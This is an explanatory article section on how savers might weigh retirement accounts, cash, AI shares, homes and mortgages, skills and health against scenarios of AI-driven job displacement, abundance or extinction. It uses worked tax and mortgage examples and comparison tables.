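People who worry about a crash are usually told to wait for prices to recover, which is good advice for a 30-year-old with a steady job but less useful for someone who has to sell during the crash. Mr. Money Mustache's *Will the AI Bubble Destroy our Retirement?* (2026) points out that $100,000 invested in shares twenty years ago has grown to $852,000, despite the 2008 financial crisis. But recoveries can take much longer than the one after 2008. Japan's main share index peaked in 1989 and didn't regain that level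 until 2024.

Anyone with a broad American share fund already has a lot of money in AI. An earlier draft of Caballero's paper cites an estimate that the largest technology firms make up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If someone with all their savings in an S&P 500 fund moved a fifth of the money to an AI fund, technology would make up about 44% of their savings. A global fund would spread the risk over more companies and countries.

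### Retirement accounts for people who doubt they will retire

American retirement accounts offer tax advantages but restrict withdrawals before age 59½. For someone who doubts they will live that long, or who expects to need the money sooner, the value of these accounts depends mainly on their employer.

A worker who earns $100 and pays income tax at 22% keeps $78 outside a retirement account. In a traditional 401(k), the whole $100 goes in before tax, but a worker who takes it out early pays the 22% tax plus a 10% penalty and keeps $68. If the employer adds 50 cents for every dollar, the account holds $150, and the worker keeps $102 even after the tax and penalty. Any match above about 15% leaves the worker with more than $78.

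A Roth IRA is an individual account for money that has already been taxed, so $78 goes in. According to the IRS's *Here's what people should know about taking early withdrawals from retirement plans*, the penalty doesn't apply to contributions that have already been taxed. But a saver who takes out investment gains before age 59½ usually owes income tax and the penalty on them.

The table adds growth of 5% a year and assumes that gains in an ordinary account face a 15% tax when the saver sells:

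| Where $100 of pay goes | Withdrawn at once | Withdrawn after 20 years, before age 59½ | Withdrawn after 20 years, at 59½ or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investment account | 78 | 188 | 188 |
| 401(k), no match | 68 | 180 | 207 |
| 401(k), 50% match | 102 | 271 | 310 |
| Roth IRA | 78 | 166 | 207 |

An employer match is worth taking even for someone who expects to withdraw the money early. A Roth IRA suits people who might need their contributions back but would leave the gains in the account. Emptying it early is worse than using an ordinary taxable account, because the gains are taxed at a higher rate.

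A layoff can also make early withdrawal cheaper. If losing their wages lowers a worker's tax rate from 22% to 12%, they keep $78 of each $100 they withdraw from the 401(k) after income tax and the 10% penalty, the same amount they would have kept if they had taken the $100 as pay.

These figures don't account for state taxes or vesting, the rule in some plans that workers keep the employer's contribution only if they stay long enough. A worker who leaves before the match vests is left with $68.

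They also assume that the worker can get the money out. The IRS's *401(k) resource guide* says that workers under 59½ generally can't withdraw their contributions while they still have the job, except after a disability or, if the plan allows it, for a hardship such as medical bills or a threatened eviction. Leaving the employer for any reason removes this restriction. So a 401(k) is more useful to someone who has been laid off than to someone who wants to spend their savings while still employed.

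Some plans also let workers borrow up to half of their vested balance, to a maximum of $50,000, but workers usually have to repay the loan within five years. If they withdraw the money instead, the 20% that the plan withholds for tax may not cover what they owe. A worker who takes out $10,000 receives $8,000. At a 22% tax rate plus the 10% penalty, they owe $3,200, so they must find another $1,200 when they file their taxes.

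The IRS lists several exceptions to the penalty, including payments spread over the saver's life expectancy, one emergency withdrawal of up to $1,000 a year, and up to $5,000 for the birth or adoption of a child. People who leave their employer in or after the year they turn 55 can also withdraw from that employer's 401(k) without the penalty. This exception doesn't apply to IRAs, so a 56-year-old who is laid off and moves the money to an IRA could lose penalty-free access to it. However, unemployed people can use IRA money, but not 401(k) money, to pay for health insurance without the penalty.

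In 2027, workers can put up to $25,500 into a 401(k) and $7,500 into an IRA, and people aged 50 and over can put in more (Stimson, *IRS raises 401(k) contribution limit by $1,000 for 2027*, 2026). Single people who earn more than $158,000 can put less into a Roth IRA, or nothing (Newsroom America, *IRS Raises 401(k) Contribution Limit to $25,500 for 2027*, 2026).

Lower earners will also be able to get a match from the government. *Millions of Americans could get extra retirement money starting in 2027* (Marsden, 2026) reports that the government will add up to 50 cents for each of the first $2,000 a person saves in a year. The money goes into a retirement account, so it can't replace an emergency fund.

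Other countries have different rules. In Britain, most people can't draw on a private pension before 55, and the age rises to 57 in April 2028. A 35-year-old there who loses their job can't count on that money, however generous the employer's match was.

### Homes, land and fixed-rate debt

Owning a home outright protects people against job displacement by reducing the income they need. In ngrislain's model, a person who earns 100 a year and needs 30 to live on can withstand wage declines of up to 11.7% a year. If 10 of that 30 is rent, owning a home would lower the minimum to 20 and let them withstand a decline of 20% a year. This slightly overstates the benefit, because owners still pay for repairs, insurance and property tax.

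A home with a large mortgage can lose most of the money its owners put into it just when they need that money. Suppose a couple buys a $400,000 house with $100,000 of their own money and a $300,000 loan at 6% for thirty years. They owe about $1,800 a month whether or not they have jobs. If they lose their wages soon afterward and local prices have fallen by 20%, the house sells for $320,000. After paying selling costs of 6% and repaying the loan, they have about $800 of their $100,000 left.

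House prices are most likely to fall where many people do the same kind of work and AI threatens it. A software engineer who buys a house in a city full of software engineers could lose income and home value at the same time. A renter there could move somewhere cheaper within a few months.

People who fear for their jobs should think carefully before using spare cash to repay a mortgage early. An extra $20,000 payment saves interest but usually doesn't reduce next month's bill. The same $20,000 in the bank would cover eleven months of payments.

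A fixed-rate loan can help a borrower if interest rates rise. A Reuters column reports growing agreement that spending on AI, which Goldman Sachs estimates at $7.6 trillion over five years, will push up real rates. In Caballero's model, real rates rise during the boom but end up lower if the boom succeeds. A borrower could often refinance after rates fall, but only with enough income to qualify for a new loan.

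Abundance could make a mortgage easier or harder to pay. If everyone received large payments from the government, the couple could easily pay their $1,800 a month. If abundance instead lowered prices, and pay fell with them, the couple would still owe $1,800 a month out of smaller salaries.

For most savers, land has fewer advantages than a home. It doesn't provide shelter, its owner has to pay property tax, and it is hard to sell a small part of it to buy groceries. Land could become very valuable if it is scarce after transformative AI, but ordinary land may stay plentiful.

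### Skills and health

Training is a form of saving, because a person gives up money now for higher pay later. Suppose a course costs $10,000 and raises someone's pay by $2,000 a year for thirty years. If the skill keeps its value, they earn an extra $60,000. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI makes the skill worthless, the expected extra pay is about $17,000, which still covers the cost. At a 20% yearly chance, it is about $8,000, less than the course costs.

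Short courses that pay off quickly are therefore safer than long degrees. The kind of skill matters too. An accountant who retrained as an electrician would be protected in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, but the training would lose its value if robots could later do electrical work.

Spending on health is useful in more outcomes. Treating a bad knee may help someone keep working if growth stays ordinary, spend less on care if AI takes their job, and enjoy abundance for longer if it arrives. It also helps them immediately, which matters to someone who fears extinction. The average American's remaining medical costs at age 70 are $122,000. If spending $2,000 on health in middle age reduced those costs by 5%, it would save $6,100, though some of the saving would go to insurers and the government.

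Nobody can sell a skill or a healthy knee to pay the rent, so neither can replace the cash buffer.

### Comparing the holdings

| Holding | Ordinary growth | Shared abundance | Displacement | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | Covers a layoff but grows little | Hardly needed | Lasts months, not decades | No use |
| Broad share fund | Usually grows well over decades | Grows, but adds little | Partial insurance | No use |
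| AI shares | May return less, or crash | Grow, but add little | Strong insurance if listed companies get the profits | No use |
| 401(k) with a match | Very good value | Adds little | Useful after a layoff, even with the penalty | No use |
| Home owned outright | Saves rent | Still pleasant to live in | Lowers the income needed | Enjoyed until then |
| Home with a large mortgage | Builds wealth slowly | Easy to repay unless pay falls | Owner may lose it | Enjoyed until then |
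| Skills | Raise pay | Useful mainly for pleasure | Help only if people still pay for them | Little use |
| Health | Longer career, lower bills | More years to enjoy | Lower bills | Enjoyed until then |

People can easily mistake several investments that depend on the same industry for a diversified portfolio. Someone who works at an AI company and has $100,000 in its stock and $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund holds about 65% of their savings in technology, and their salary depends on the same industry.

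Another mistake is to judge insurance by whether it has paid out. If AI shares do badly for five years while someone's wages keep rising, the insurance hasn't failed, just as fire insurance isn't wasted when the house doesn't burn down. But if the shares fall while AI is taking the person's work, other companies are probably getting the profits, and the person should reconsider holding those shares.

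A couple may also choose a home or loan they can afford only if both keep their jobs. The couple with the $1,800 mortgage could test whether one salary is enough by living on it for six months before they buy and saving the other. If they manage it, they will also have built up much of their cash buffer.
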